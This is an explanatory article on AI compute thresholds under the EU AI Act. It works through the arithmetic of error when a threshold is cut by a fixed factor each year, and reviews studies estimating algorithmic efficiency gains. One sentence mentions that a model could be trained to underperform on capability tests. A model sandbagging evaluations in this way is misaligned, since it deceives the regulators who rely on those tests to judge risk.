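# Compounding error when an AI compute threshold is cut by a fixed factor each year

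## Why a compute threshold might be cut every year

Suppose a regulator divides an AI compute threshold by three every year to keep pace with better training methods, but those methods only halve the computation needed for a given level of capability each year. After five years the threshold is nearly eight times too low, and the rule covers far weaker models than its drafters intended.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which an AI model falls under a rule. During training, a model acquires its abilities as computers pass data through its parameters, a very large set of numbers, and adjust them step by step to improve its predictions. The unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as the multiplication of two decimal numbers. The count covers the whole of training, unlike chip speed, which is measured in operations per second. *The Role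 of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled.

Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that speed, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would need about 4,400 A100s for twelve weeks. In practice it would need more chips, because they rarely reach their rated speed.

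### What the threshold triggers

The European Union's AI Act contains a threshold of exactly that size. Under *Article 51* (European Commission), a general-purpose model is legally presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP. Such a model counts as one with systemic risk, meaning roughly that its failure or misuse could cause society-wide harm. According to Heim and Koessler, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and intrusion. A provider can rebut the presumption by showing that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on grounds such as its number of users (European Commission, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, 2024).

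These duties have been enforceable since 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*, the Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, commission independent evaluations and, in an extreme case, order a model off the market, and providers that fail to comply with its requests can be fined up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. Whether a model falls above or below the threshold therefore matters a good deal to its developer.

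In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it when he took office.

### Why regulators count computation at all

Everyone in this debate accepts that computation is at best an indirect measure of danger. Heim and Koessler, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, link the two through three correlations. More training computation goes with lower loss, meaning less error in a model's predictions. Lower loss goes with greater capability on real tasks, though sometimes in jumps. Greater capability goes with greater risk, though risk also depends on who uses the model and how well society can defend itself. Each correlation is loose, and they call computation a very crude proxy for risk.

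Supporters defend a compute threshold on practical grounds. A developer can estimate how much computation it will use before training starts, because reserving thousands of chips for months takes planning. A regulator can therefore require precautions during training as well as after it. The company providing the computing power can check the amount used without seeing the model's design. A developer who uses less computation to avoid the rule will get a weaker model if its methods stay the same. Capability tests track risk more closely, but they can't be run until there is a model to test, and a developer can choose favorable tests or train the model to underperform on them.

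For these reasons Heim and Koessler want the threshold to serve as an initial filter that picks out the models that deserve a closer look. Evaluations would then determine which safeguards each model needs. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* takes the same view and adds that any such threshold should come with a mechanism for updating it.

There is also some disagreement about which computation to count. The explanatory preamble (the recitals) of the EU Act includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data along with the main training run. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, partly because the later stages usually took only about 1 per cent as much computation when they wrote. But those stages can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would. If a rule leaves them out, progress in fine-tuning looks to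 the regulator like a fall in the computation needed for a given capability.

### Better methods and cheaper chips

A compute threshold might be cut every year because the training computation needed to reach a fixed level of capability keeps falling as researchers find better model architectures and training procedures and learn to get more out of the same data. This drop is called the algorithmic efficiency gain. Research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* estimates that it is equivalent to doubling the computation budget every nine months.

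If a model needed 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in the year the EU threshold took effect, and the compute needed to match it halves each year, another developer could match it a year later with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and stay below the threshold. Heim and Koessler distinguish this ordinary technical progress from deliberate attempts to get round the rule. But it still means that the level of capability corresponding to the threshold keeps rising for as long as the number is unchanged.

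Cheaper hardware also makes AI development less expensive, so more developers can cross a threshold, but it doesn't change what a model at the threshold can do. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys from machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years. On their 2024 figures, a run of 10^25 FLOP cost some 7 million dollars in chip rental alone. Two years of hardware progress would bring that down to about 3.5 million. More developers could then afford the run, but with unchanged methods it would still produce the same model.

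Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act names "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" together as developments that may call for an amendment. Heim and Koessler suspect that this reflects a misunderstanding. They consider falling hardware costs a legitimate reason to revisit a threshold, because lower costs bring more developers, including smaller ones, within its scope, but not a reason to lower it.

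### Revision by regulators or by rule

Heim and Koessler distinguish two ways to keep a threshold current. Legislators can set a fixed value and have a regulator revise it, or they can set a rule that changes the value automatically. The EU and the United States both chose a fixed value. In the EU, the Commission must amend the threshold "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art. It does so through a delegated act, a measure it adopts itself under powers granted in the law, so changing the threshold does not require the full legislative procedure.

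The EU's experience shows how slowly such a revision can come. In July 2025 the Commission was preparing to brief member states on a plan to update the threshold, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), a report for the regulatory news service MLex. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the figure dated from 2023, that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the Commission had still not committed to changing it. Amendments to the Act came into force on 27 July 2026. They postponed the duties on high-risk AI systems but did not suspend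 or defer those on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The European Commission's consolidated text of that date still sets the threshold at 10^25.

Heim and Koessler thought that regulators should review the threshold at least every couple of months. A rule that moves the threshold automatically is attractive by comparison because it needs no new decision each time and developers can see years ahead where it will be.

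Such a rule could take several forms. Heim and Koessler mention a threshold tied to the largest training run at any given time, or set at a tenth of it. The annual cut is another. The regulator fixes a starting threshold, T, and an assumed factor, a, and divides the threshold by a once a year, so that after n years it equals

T / a^n

If the threshold starts at 10^25 FLOP and is cut by an assumed factor of 3 each year, it falls to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP after one year, 1.1 × 10^24 after two and about 4.1 × 10^22 after five.

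The schedule is meant to keep the threshold at the same level of capability. If a model only just crosses the threshold in the first year, an equally capable model built with fifth-year methods should also only just cross it. This requires the assumed factor, a, to match the true factor, g, by which the computation needed for a fixed capability is divided each year. If g is constant, the correct threshold after n years is T / g^n. The regulator chooses a but can only estimate g, which depends on what researchers discover.

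Cutting the threshold every year is meant to hold capability constant, whereas tying it to the largest training run keeps the rule on the most advanced models, however capable they become. Both rules are "dynamic", but the second raises the threshold as the largest runs grow. The computation in those runs had been growing about fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote. If that continued, a threshold that started at 10^25 and followed the largest run would reach about 10^28 after five years, roughly 250,000 times the figure that annual division by three gives.

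An annual cut would suit a legislator who worries that a model able to do a certain kind of damage can still do it after stronger models have appeared. The EU Act leans instead towards the most advanced models. It defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which Heim and Koessler read as a reference to a group that changes over time. The European Commission has said that it may update the threshold to keep it singling out "the most advanced models". France and Germany have also pushed for a higher threshold to relieve their own companies, as Bertuzzi reported in 2025.

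### Efficiency gains as an upper limit

Even that legislator may not need to cut the threshold as fast as efficiency improves. Heim and Koessler argue that this rate is only the upper limit on how fast a threshold needs to fall to keep catching models of a given level of risk. Risk also depends on factors other than capability, and those change too. Society may get better at handling attacks and failures, for instance because AI helps those who defend computer networks more than those who attack them. A model that deserved scrutiny one year might then deserve less a few years later, even if its abilities haven't changed.

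Suppose better methods halve the computation a given model requires in a year. Over the same year, defences improve, so the weakest model worth a regulator's attention is now one that would have required 1.5 times the old threshold under the old methods. The threshold should then fall by a factor of 2 / 1.5, or about 1.3. A regulator who divided it by two would cut too far, even after measuring the efficiency gain correctly.

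Regulators set the present thresholds as a precaution, when they knew little about what models at that level could do. If experience shows that models just above a threshold are harmless, regulators have a reason to raise it, and Heim and Koessler expect a precautionary threshold to move up as understanding improves. The burden on smaller developers is another reason for a higher threshold. The formula T / a^n has no term for either reason, and Heim and Koessler would let regulators amend even a threshold that moves by rule.

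"Upper limit" is still a little strong for the argument given, because some of the listed conditions can worsen. Malicious users may become more numerous or more skilled, and AI may turn out to favour attack over defence. A given capability would then carry more risk than before, and a threshold meant to track risk would have to be cut by more than the efficiency gain. The limit is firm only if the aim is constant capability, since cutting by more than g then always overshoots; if the aim is constant risk, it depends on the expectation that defences will at least keep up.

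No AI rule now in force appears to cut its threshold by a fixed factor every year. The EU's threshold changes only when the Commission amends it. The American order, which is no longer in force, required the Secretary of Commerce to update its thresholds regularly but set no formula for doing so.

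## How the error multiplies: the arithmetic

No such schedule appears to be in force, so there is no record of how large the error gets in practice. But it can be calculated from the assumed factor, a, and the true factor, g. The threshold calculations below were done for this reference.

### The drift formula

Drift is the scheduled threshold, T / a^n, divided by the correct one, T / g^n. In that division T cancels out:

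drift after n years = (g / a)^n

A drift of 1 means no error. Below 1, the threshold is too low because the regulator has cut it too much; above 1, it is too high. The proportional error does not depend on the starting value, and it depends on the two factors only through their ratio. A regulator who divides by 6 each year when the true factor is 4 therefore goes wrong at the same rate as one who divides by 3 when the true factor is 2.

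Taking logarithms turns the repeated multiplication into addition:

ln(drift) = n × (ln g − ln a)

So the logarithm of drift changes by the same amount each year, which is −0.405 when a = 3 and g = 2. The threshold is too low by a factor of 1.5 after one cut, 2.25 after two, 3.4 after three and 5.1 after four. The regulator's error is the same size each year, but each new error multiplies the earlier ones.

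The formula holds if the threshold was correct on the day it took effect, the aim is constant capability, and one true factor applies to every developer and every level of capability. It also requires that both factors stay the same from year to year, that nobody resets the threshold, and that the comparison is made just after a cut.

If the threshold started k times too high, the scheduled figure after n years is k × (g / a)^n times the correct one. The starting error contributes the same factor, k, every year. If a threshold started at twice the correct value and the regulator divided it by a = 3 each year when the true factor was g = 2, it would be too low from the second cut onwards, and too low by a factor of 3.8 after five years.

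### Five years from 10^26 FLOP

This example starts at 10^26 FLOP, the figure that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives for President Biden's executive order. Suppose the schedule divides the threshold by 3 each year, but the true factor is 2. After five cuts, the threshold has been divided by 3^5, or 243, which leaves 4.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Dividing by 2^5, or 32, would have left the correct value of 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, so the threshold is 7.6 times too low.

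If the regulator instead assumes 2 and the true factor is 3, the threshold is 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, 7.6 times the correct figure of 4.1 × 10^23. The scheduled figure is 87 per cent below the correct one in the first case and about 660 per cent above it in the second, although the gap is about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP in both. Ratios and logarithms treat the two errors alike, which is a good reason to use them.

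Someone could easily mistake a yearly factor of 2 for 3, because published estimates vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate of 3.22 a year, based on the price of running models, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.54 to 6.75. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) quotes estimates for training that range from 3 to 60.

An error of 7.6 times is hard to picture, and it helps to convert it into time. The correct threshold falls by a factor of g a year, so a gap in the threshold corresponds to

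years of error = |ln(drift)| / ln g

The overshoot puts the schedule 2.03 / 0.693, or about 2.9 years, ahead of the correct path. The schedule reaches 4.1 × 10^23 FLOP after five years and the correct path after 7.9, so a developer planning a training run of that size would come under the rule almost three years early. The undershoot puts the schedule 2.03 / 1.099, or about 1.8 years, behind. It reaches 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP after five years, but the correct path passes that level after about 3.2, so for nearly two years developers could carry out training runs of that size without the scrutiny the rule was meant to impose.

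The same 7.6-fold error amounts to less time in the undershoot case because the correct threshold is falling faster. If the true factor is 2, each annual cut by 3 puts the schedule another seven months ahead. If the true factor is 3, each annual cut by 2 puts it a little over four months further behind.

### Between one cut and the next

Methods improve all year, but the threshold moves only once a year. If efficiency improves at a steady rate within the year, the threshold is almost three times too high on the day before each cut, even when a and g are both exactly 3. Each cut closes this gap, which then grows again, and any error from a wrong factor comes on top of it.

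In the overshoot case, the threshold is 7.6 times too low just after the fifth cut. Another year of progress halves the correct value, leaving the threshold 3.8 times too low, and the sixth cut then makes it 11.4 times too low. In the undershoot case, the threshold goes from 7.6 to 22.8 times too high over the same year, and the sixth cut brings it back to 11.4. An overshoot is therefore largest just after a cut, when an undershoot is smallest. A regulator could reduce these swings by cutting monthly, each time by the twelfth root of the annual factor, but the error would still grow by the same factor each year.

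### Other pairs of factors

The table shows how many times too low or too high the threshold would be just after the last cut, under the assumptions above.

| Assumed factor (a) | True factor (g) | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1.5 too low | 3.4 too low | 7.6 too low | 58 too low |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 too high | 3.4 too high | 7.6 too high | 58 too high |
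| 3 | 2.83 | 1.06 too low | 1.2 too low | 1.3 too low | 1.8 too low |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 too low | 2.4 too low | 4.2 too low | 18 too low |
| 3 | 4 | 1.3 too high | 2.4 too high | 4.2 too high | 18 too high |
| 3 | 6 | 2 too high | 8 too high | 32 too high | 1,024 too high |
| 3 | 10 | 3.3 too high | 37 too high | 412 too high | 169,000 too high |

A true factor of 2.83 corresponds to a halving time of eight months. A schedule that divides by 3 would fit this well, leaving the threshold too low by a factor of less than 2 even after ten years. At the other end of the table, the schedule becomes useless within a few years. Doubling the period squares the error, so a factor of 7.6 after five years becomes a factor of 58 after ten.

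The formula also gives the accuracy a regulator needs. To keep the threshold within a factor of 2 of the correct value after five years, a and g can differ by at most a factor of the fifth root of 2, or about 1.15. If the schedule divides by 3 each year, the true factor must be between about 2.6 and 3.4. Over ten years, a and g can differ by at most a factor of 1.07, so the true factor must be between roughly 2.8 and 3.2.

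### Bias and random misses

The calculation so far assumes that the true factor is the same every year, but one year may bring a large improvement in training methods and the next very little. If each year has its own true factor, the drift is the product of the yearly ratios, and its logarithm is the sum of the logarithms of those ratios. That sum grows more slowly when misses in opposite directions cancel.

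Suppose the schedule divides the threshold by 3 each year, while the true factor is either 2 or 4.5, with equal probability and independently of other years. Each cut is wrong by a factor of 1.5, as in the main example, but the direction varies. Over five years there are 32 equally likely sequences. In 20 of them the errors largely cancel, leaving the threshold off by a factor of 1.5. In ten it is off by a factor of 3.4. It is off by a factor of 7.6 only in the two sequences where every error goes in the same direction.

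For independent misses that average zero in logarithms, statisticians measure the typical size of the sum by its standard deviation, which grows with the square root of the number of years. If the typical yearly miss is a factor of 1.5, the typical error after n years is

1.5^√n

The typical error from random yearly misses is a factor of about 2.5 after five years and 3.6 after ten. A constant bias of the same size gives factors of 7.6 and 58. "Typical" means one standard deviation. If the logarithms of the misses are normally distributed, the threshold after five years will be within a factor of 2.5 of the correct value about two times in three. An error of a factor of 7.6 or more, in either direction, would occur in about one schedule in forty.

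A real schedule is likely to suffer from both, and there is evidence on how they combine in other technologies. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied the falling costs of 53 products, from transistors to beer. They extended past trends forward and split the logarithm of the forecast error into two parts. One is the error in the estimated trend multiplied by the number of years, which is the equivalent of the constant bias. The other is the sum of the random shocks that arrive in the meantime. If the forecaster estimates the trend from m years of change and projects it n years ahead, the squared error is roughly proportional to

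n + n² / m

The n term comes from the shocks and the n² / m term from the wrong trend. The two are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the data. In longer forecasts, the wrong trend adds more error than the shocks.

This shows how much a short record can add to the error in a compute threshold. The example assumes that yearly shocks are independent, that their typical size is a known factor of 1.5, and that the true trend does not change. If the regulator knew the trend perfectly, the typical error after five years would be a factor of 2.5, as above. If it had to estimate the trend from five years of data, the typical error would be a factor of 3.6. After ten years, the typical error would be a factor of 3.6 with the known trend and 9.2 with the trend estimated from five years of data.

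Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making 6,391 forecasts from past dates, each fitted to the five most recent yearly changes and reaching up to twenty years ahead. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice what independent shocks would have produced. They got a good match by assuming that part of each year's shock carried over into the next, so that years of fast progress tended to cluster.

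Errors that cluster in this way cancel less. With the carry-over that fitted Farmer and Lafond's data, a typical yearly miss by a factor of 1.5 would grow to a factor of about 3.3 after five years, even if the regulator knew the long-run trend. The square-root rule therefore somewhat understates the error if AI progress clusters in the same way.

The yearly miss of 1.5 may also be too low. Across the 53 products, costs that fell faster also fell more erratically. Farmer and Lafond fitted a straight line to this relationship, and it implies a typical yearly shock of about 1.7 for a technology whose cost halves each year. This is weak evidence about training methods, because the data cover the prices of goods that firms were already selling, and only one product, DNA sequencing, fell in cost faster than that. But it gives no reason to expect a fast trend to be smooth.

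### A true factor that rises

The true factor can also change after a regulator has measured it correctly. Suppose g is 3 in the first year and then rises by 20 per cent a year, while the schedule keeps dividing by 3. The true factors over five years are 3, 3.6, 4.3, 5.2 and 6.2. The first cut is right, but the second leaves the threshold at 1.2 times the correct level, the third at 1.7 times, the fourth at 3 times and the fifth at 6.2 times. If the threshold started at 10^26 FLOP, the schedule puts it at 4.1 × 10^23 after five cuts, while the correct figure is about 6.6 × 10^22.

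In general, the drift in this case is

1.2^(n(n − 1)/2)

The exponent is the sum of the rises accumulated by each year: none in the first year, one in the second, two in the third and so on. The logarithm of drift grows roughly with the square of time, so the error curve gets steeper on a logarithmic chart. The error stays below that from a constant bias of 1.5 for the first five years, but is larger by the sixth cut, at 15.4 against 11.4. After ten years the threshold is about 3,700 times too high. If g instead started at 3 and were divided by 1.2 each year, the threshold would be too low by the same factors.

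Two mistakes can also offset each other for a time. If g starts at 2 and rises by 20 per cent a year while the regulator divides by 3 each year, the threshold is too low by a factor of nearly 2 after three years. By the fifth year, faster progress has made up most of the difference, and the threshold is too low by a factor of only 1.2. A year later it is too high by a factor of 1.35, and the error is growing quickly. A regulator who checked only in the fifth year would find a threshold close to the right level but a cutting rate well below the current true factor.

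There is a plausible reason for g to rise in AI. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that models able to automate AI research could drive rapid algorithmic progress. Farmer and Lafond found no such pattern in their 53 technologies. They found no strong support for errors growing faster than their formula implies, and progress at long horizons tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although for horizons of up to eleven years they could not distinguish this from chance. But none of those technologies could do the research that improved it, so the comparison does little to rule out an acceleration in AI. The 20 per cent is only an illustration, but at other rates of increase the error would also start small and then become very large.

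### Why the mean correct threshold exceeds the median

Uncertainty about the true factor has another effect, even if that factor is constant and the regulator's best guess is unbiased. Suppose g is constant and equally likely to be 2 or 3. If the threshold starts at 10^26 FLOP, the correct threshold after five years is either 3.1 × 10^24 or 4.1 × 10^23, with a mean of 1.8 × 10^24.

A regulator might instead use a middle rate. The geometric mean of 2 and 3 is the square root of 6, or about 2.45, and dividing by that each year for five years gives a threshold of 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The average of the thresholds for annual factors of 2 and 3 is 1.56 times higher after five years and 3.9 times higher after ten. The average is higher because equal factors above and below the middle threshold are unequal amounts of compute. At five years, going up by a factor of 2.8 adds about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, while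 going down by the same factor removes only 0.7 × 10^24.

Economists know this effect from discounting, the practice of converting future money into present value at an annual rate. *Discounting the distant future* (Newell and Pizer, 2003) gives the example of a project that pays 1,000 dollars in 200 years, when the discount rate is equally likely to be 1 or 7 per cent. At the average rate of 4 per cent, the payment is worth 34 cents today. Averaging the present values at the two rates gives 68 dollars, 200 times as much. The same algebra applies to the correct threshold, because it shrinks by a constant factor each year, just as a present value does for each year of delay.

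With a continuous range of possibilities, let the logarithm of g have a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and keep the assumption that g, though unknown, never changes. The median correct threshold after n years is the one obtained by dividing by the median value of g each year. The mean exceeds it by the ratio

mean / median = exp(n² × s² / 2)

This is the permanent-uncertainty part of Newell and Pizer's discounting formula. The n² appears because the same error in the rate is repeated every year, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is proportional to n and its variance to n².

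If the median factor is 3 and s = 0.2, the true factor has a two-in-three chance of lying between about 2.5 and 3.7. The ratio of mean to median is then 1.02 after one year, 1.2 after three, 1.65 after five and 7.4 after ten. The logarithm of this ratio is four times as large after ten years as after five.

In *Geometric or Arithmetic Mean*, Jacquier, Kane and Marcus (2003) analysed the corresponding problem for investors who estimate an average return from past data and compound it into the future. In one example, an investor expects a dollar to grow to $3.30 in ten years. Raising the estimated return by one standard error raises the forecast by $1.50, but lowering it by the same amount reduces the forecast by only $1. This asymmetry biases forecasts upward, and the bias grows with the square of the forecast period and shrinks as the historical record gets longer.

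The gap between the mean and the median also depends on whether the unknown rate persists. If the true factor varied independently each year around a known centre, typically deviating by a factor of 1.5, the mean would be only 1.5 times the median after five years. If the regulator were equally unsure about a factor that never changed, the mean would be 7.8 times the median. Newell and Pizer similarly point out that uncertainty about interest rates has little effect on distant values when a high year is likely to be followed by a low one.

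*Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (Weitzman, 1998) averages compounded discount factors rather than the rates, and finds that the scenario with the lowest rate eventually determines the whole average. In the example with g at 2 or 3, the slower rate accounts for 88 per cent of the mean correct threshold after five years and 98 per cent after ten. A schedule that followed the mean would divide the threshold by the equivalent of 2.4 a year over one year, 2.24 over five and 2.14 over ten, and this figure would keep approaching 2, the slowest progress the regulator considered possible.

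This makes the mean sensitive to unlikely cases. A normal distribution for the logarithm of g allows a small chance that g is below 1, which would mean that training becomes less efficient every year. Over a long enough period, that possibility dominates the mean. With a median of 3 and s = 0.2, the mean correct threshold starts to rise after about 27 years. With s = 0.45, it starts to rise within six. Newell and Pizer had the same problem with negative interest rates and changed their model to exclude them. A regulator who wanted to use the mean would similarly have to decide how slow progress could possibly be, and the mean would depend more on that decision each year.

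The median has no such problem. Farmer and Lafond forecast median costs partly because doing so doesn't require an estimate of the variance. A schedule that divides by the median value of g is as likely to leave the threshold too high as too low. It can still look biased if someone averages the ratios between the scheduled and correct thresholds. With s = 0.2, the scheduled threshold after five years is on average 1.65 times the correct one, and the correct threshold is also on average 1.65 times the scheduled one. The first average makes the regulator's cuts look too small and the second makes them look too large. Both averages exceed 1 because large ratios raise an average more than small ratios lower it. The average of the logarithms of the ratios is zero, which shows no bias in either direction.

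## What statistical studies say about the size of the error

A regulator has to estimate the true factor from the record of released models. Several research groups have tried, and their central estimates range from about 2.5 to 60 a year. Nobody observes the efficiency gain directly, so most of the studies measure how much models have improved, subtract the part that extra computation explains, and credit the rest to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists estimate productivity, as the growth in output that growth in inputs leaves unexplained. Anything else that raises test scores therefore also counts as progress in methods, and so does any mistake in the computation figures.

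### Language models from 2012 to 2023

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) collects results for about 231 language models released over eleven years. The tests measured how well each model predicted the next piece of text in Wikipedia articles and in the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text.

The study started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters, N, and its amount of training data, D. It then multiplied each quantity by a constant factor for every year of progress, as if later models had more parameters and training data than they really did. Fitting the equation to observed errors gives the growth rates of these "effective" quantities. Training computation is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two rates add up to the growth rate of effective computation. The study compared about 90 versions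 of the equation and kept one that did well at predicting results left out of the fitting.

The computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent interval of around 5 to 14 months. This is equivalent to falling by a factor of 2.8 each year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3.

If a regulator bases its schedule on the 8-month figure, the threshold halves 7.5 times in five years, falling by a factor of 181 from 10^26 to 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP. If the true halving time is 5 months, the threshold should have halved 12 times, to 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, and the schedule's figure is about 23 times too high. If the true halving time is 14 months, it should have halved only 4.3 times, to 5.1 × 10^24 FLOP, and the schedule's figure is about 9 times too low.

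This is the narrowest interval from the main studies, but it describes an average over a period that ended in 2023 and covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The figures are still in use, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar range of roughly 2 to 6 a year, taken from a 2024 study.

### Estimates from newer models

Benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, often become too easy within a year or two, so it is hard to track progress with them for long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Each model gets a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, and the difference between them predicts how well the model does on the benchmark. Two models that took different tests can then be compared through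 other models that took both tests.

To extract the efficiency gain, they assumed that

capability = k × ln(training computation) + b

where k is the capability that extra computation buys and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models within a family share the same methods and differ in size. The average k was 0.168, and among the most capable models b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly factor is therefore e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6.

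Estimates differ widely across the three families. LLaMA 2 gives a factor of 4, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 to 10, while LLaMA 3.1 gives 20, with an interval from 7 to 50. In the LLaMA 3.1 family, extra computation added less capability, so the equation attributes more of the overall progress to better methods. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of that result but had no strong reason to drop it, and they give the full range as 1 to 50, where 1 means no improvement in methods.

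On much the same data, another method, which estimated k from all the models at once, gave a factor of 2.7, and a simple regression on computation and release date gave 20. Schedules based on those two numbers would differ by a factor of 7.4 after one year and about 22,000 after five.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a different measure of ability, the time horizon that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates for each model. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. The paper estimates that doubling a model's training computation lengthens its horizon by a little over a third. Horizons had grown faster than the increase in computation could explain, and the remainder implies that efficiency improved by a factor of about 3.5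 a year. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 1.9 to 37. The upper end is so high because the method divides by the estimated effect of computation, so a low estimate of that effect produces a very large factor.

That estimate also depends on the period used. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites METR's updated figures, in which the horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 but every 131 days from 2023. If computation grew no faster in the later years and had the same effect, the faster doubling would make the implied factor about four times as large.

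In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tracked the cost of running models on benchmarks from April 2024 to late 2025. To separate better methods from commercial pressures, they used models that anyone can download and run, whose prices should stay close to cost, and adjusted for falling hardware prices. On a test of graduate-level science questions, this gave the price-based estimate mentioned earlier, a factor of 3.22 a year. The estimate on a mathematics test was 3.28, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.36 to 7.89. Both figures use only models that improved on earlier ones in price or score. When every downloadable model is included, the science figure drops to 0.85, which would mean that efficiency got slightly worse.

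These costs are for running a model, not training it. Gundlach and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that the computation needed to run a model grows with the square root of the computation needed to train it. By that rule, a threefold fall in running costs would correspond to roughly a tenfold fall in training computation. But a developer can also make a model cheap to run by training a small one for longer, which uses more training computation. The price data therefore give only a rough estimate of g.

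*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the newest estimate, from October 2026, of about 2.5 a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. The estimate pools the price-based figure with three training-based ones.

### Catching up with an existing model

The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), which estimates how quickly the training computation needed to match an existing model falls after that model appears. Scher combined estimates of training computation from the research group Epoch AI with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each level on the index, he fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less computation than any before them.

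Scher's median line fell 16-fold a year, and his weighted average, with weights he chose by judgement, was about 60-fold. Estimates for single levels ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. After also considering other research, he expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

The table shows the error that each interval would imply for a schedule based on the central estimate, assuming the true factor stays at one end of the interval for five years.

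| Study | Central factor | Interval | Threshold if the low end is true | Threshold if the high end is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 2.5 | 1.5–7.5 (range) | 12 times too low | 245 times too high |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8 | 1.8–5.3 (95%) | 9 times too low | 23 times too high |
| Gundlach and colleagues, science test | 3.2 | 1.5–6.8 (90%) | 40 times too low | 40 times too high |
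| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 | 1.9–37 (95%) | 20 times too low | 126,000 times too high |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 1–50 (range) | 7,800 times too low | 40,000 times too high |
| Scher | 20 | 2–200 (80%) | 100,000 times too low | 100,000 times too high |

After one year, none of these errors would be much more than tenfold. The intervals aren't strictly comparable, since Scher's is a personal forecast and the 2025 range from Ho and colleagues spans three model families. Most of them also assume the study's own method is right, so they leave out uncertainty about the choice of method.

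### Objections to the sixtyfold figure

One critic argued that Scher's result was largely due to two models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. The critic said both had used a great deal of computation for their capabilities, so the next models to match them were bound to look efficient. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic withdrew the claim but noted that the fall in the average was still a big change from removing two models.

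The critic also thought the method couldn't be trusted because minor choices changed its results so much, and this objection was harder to answer. When Scher used only the models with the most reliable computation figures, the estimated progress was almost nothing at one level and a factor of more than 19,000 a year at another. Scher agreed that no particular number deserved confidence, which is why his forecast was so wide. But he noted that even the lower results were generally above the threefold rate he had previously believed.

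Scher had disclosed that some of the scores were estimates, especially those for older models, and a reader thought he should have given this more attention. Scher replied that starting the analysis in July 2024, when most scores came from actual tests, gave much the same answer.

Scher and the critic ended up with fairly similar predictions. Scher predicted that the computation needed to match a particular DeepSeek model from September 2025 would fall by a factor of 20 within a year. The critic, taking Scher's data at face value, predicted a factor of about 13, with an 80 per cent interval of roughly 4 to 63. The critic expected this measure to overstate real progress in methods, but agreed that a factor of 3 was too low for catching up.

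### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the gap arises because matching an old capability is easier than advancing the frontier. A developer trying to match an existing model knows that it can be done, may know how, and can often train on that model's output. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) shows how much this difference matters within a single set of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The study separates the effect of computation from progress shared across the field and from the advantages of particular developers. Shared progress cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first part of the period and the last, or a factor of about 3.5 a year.

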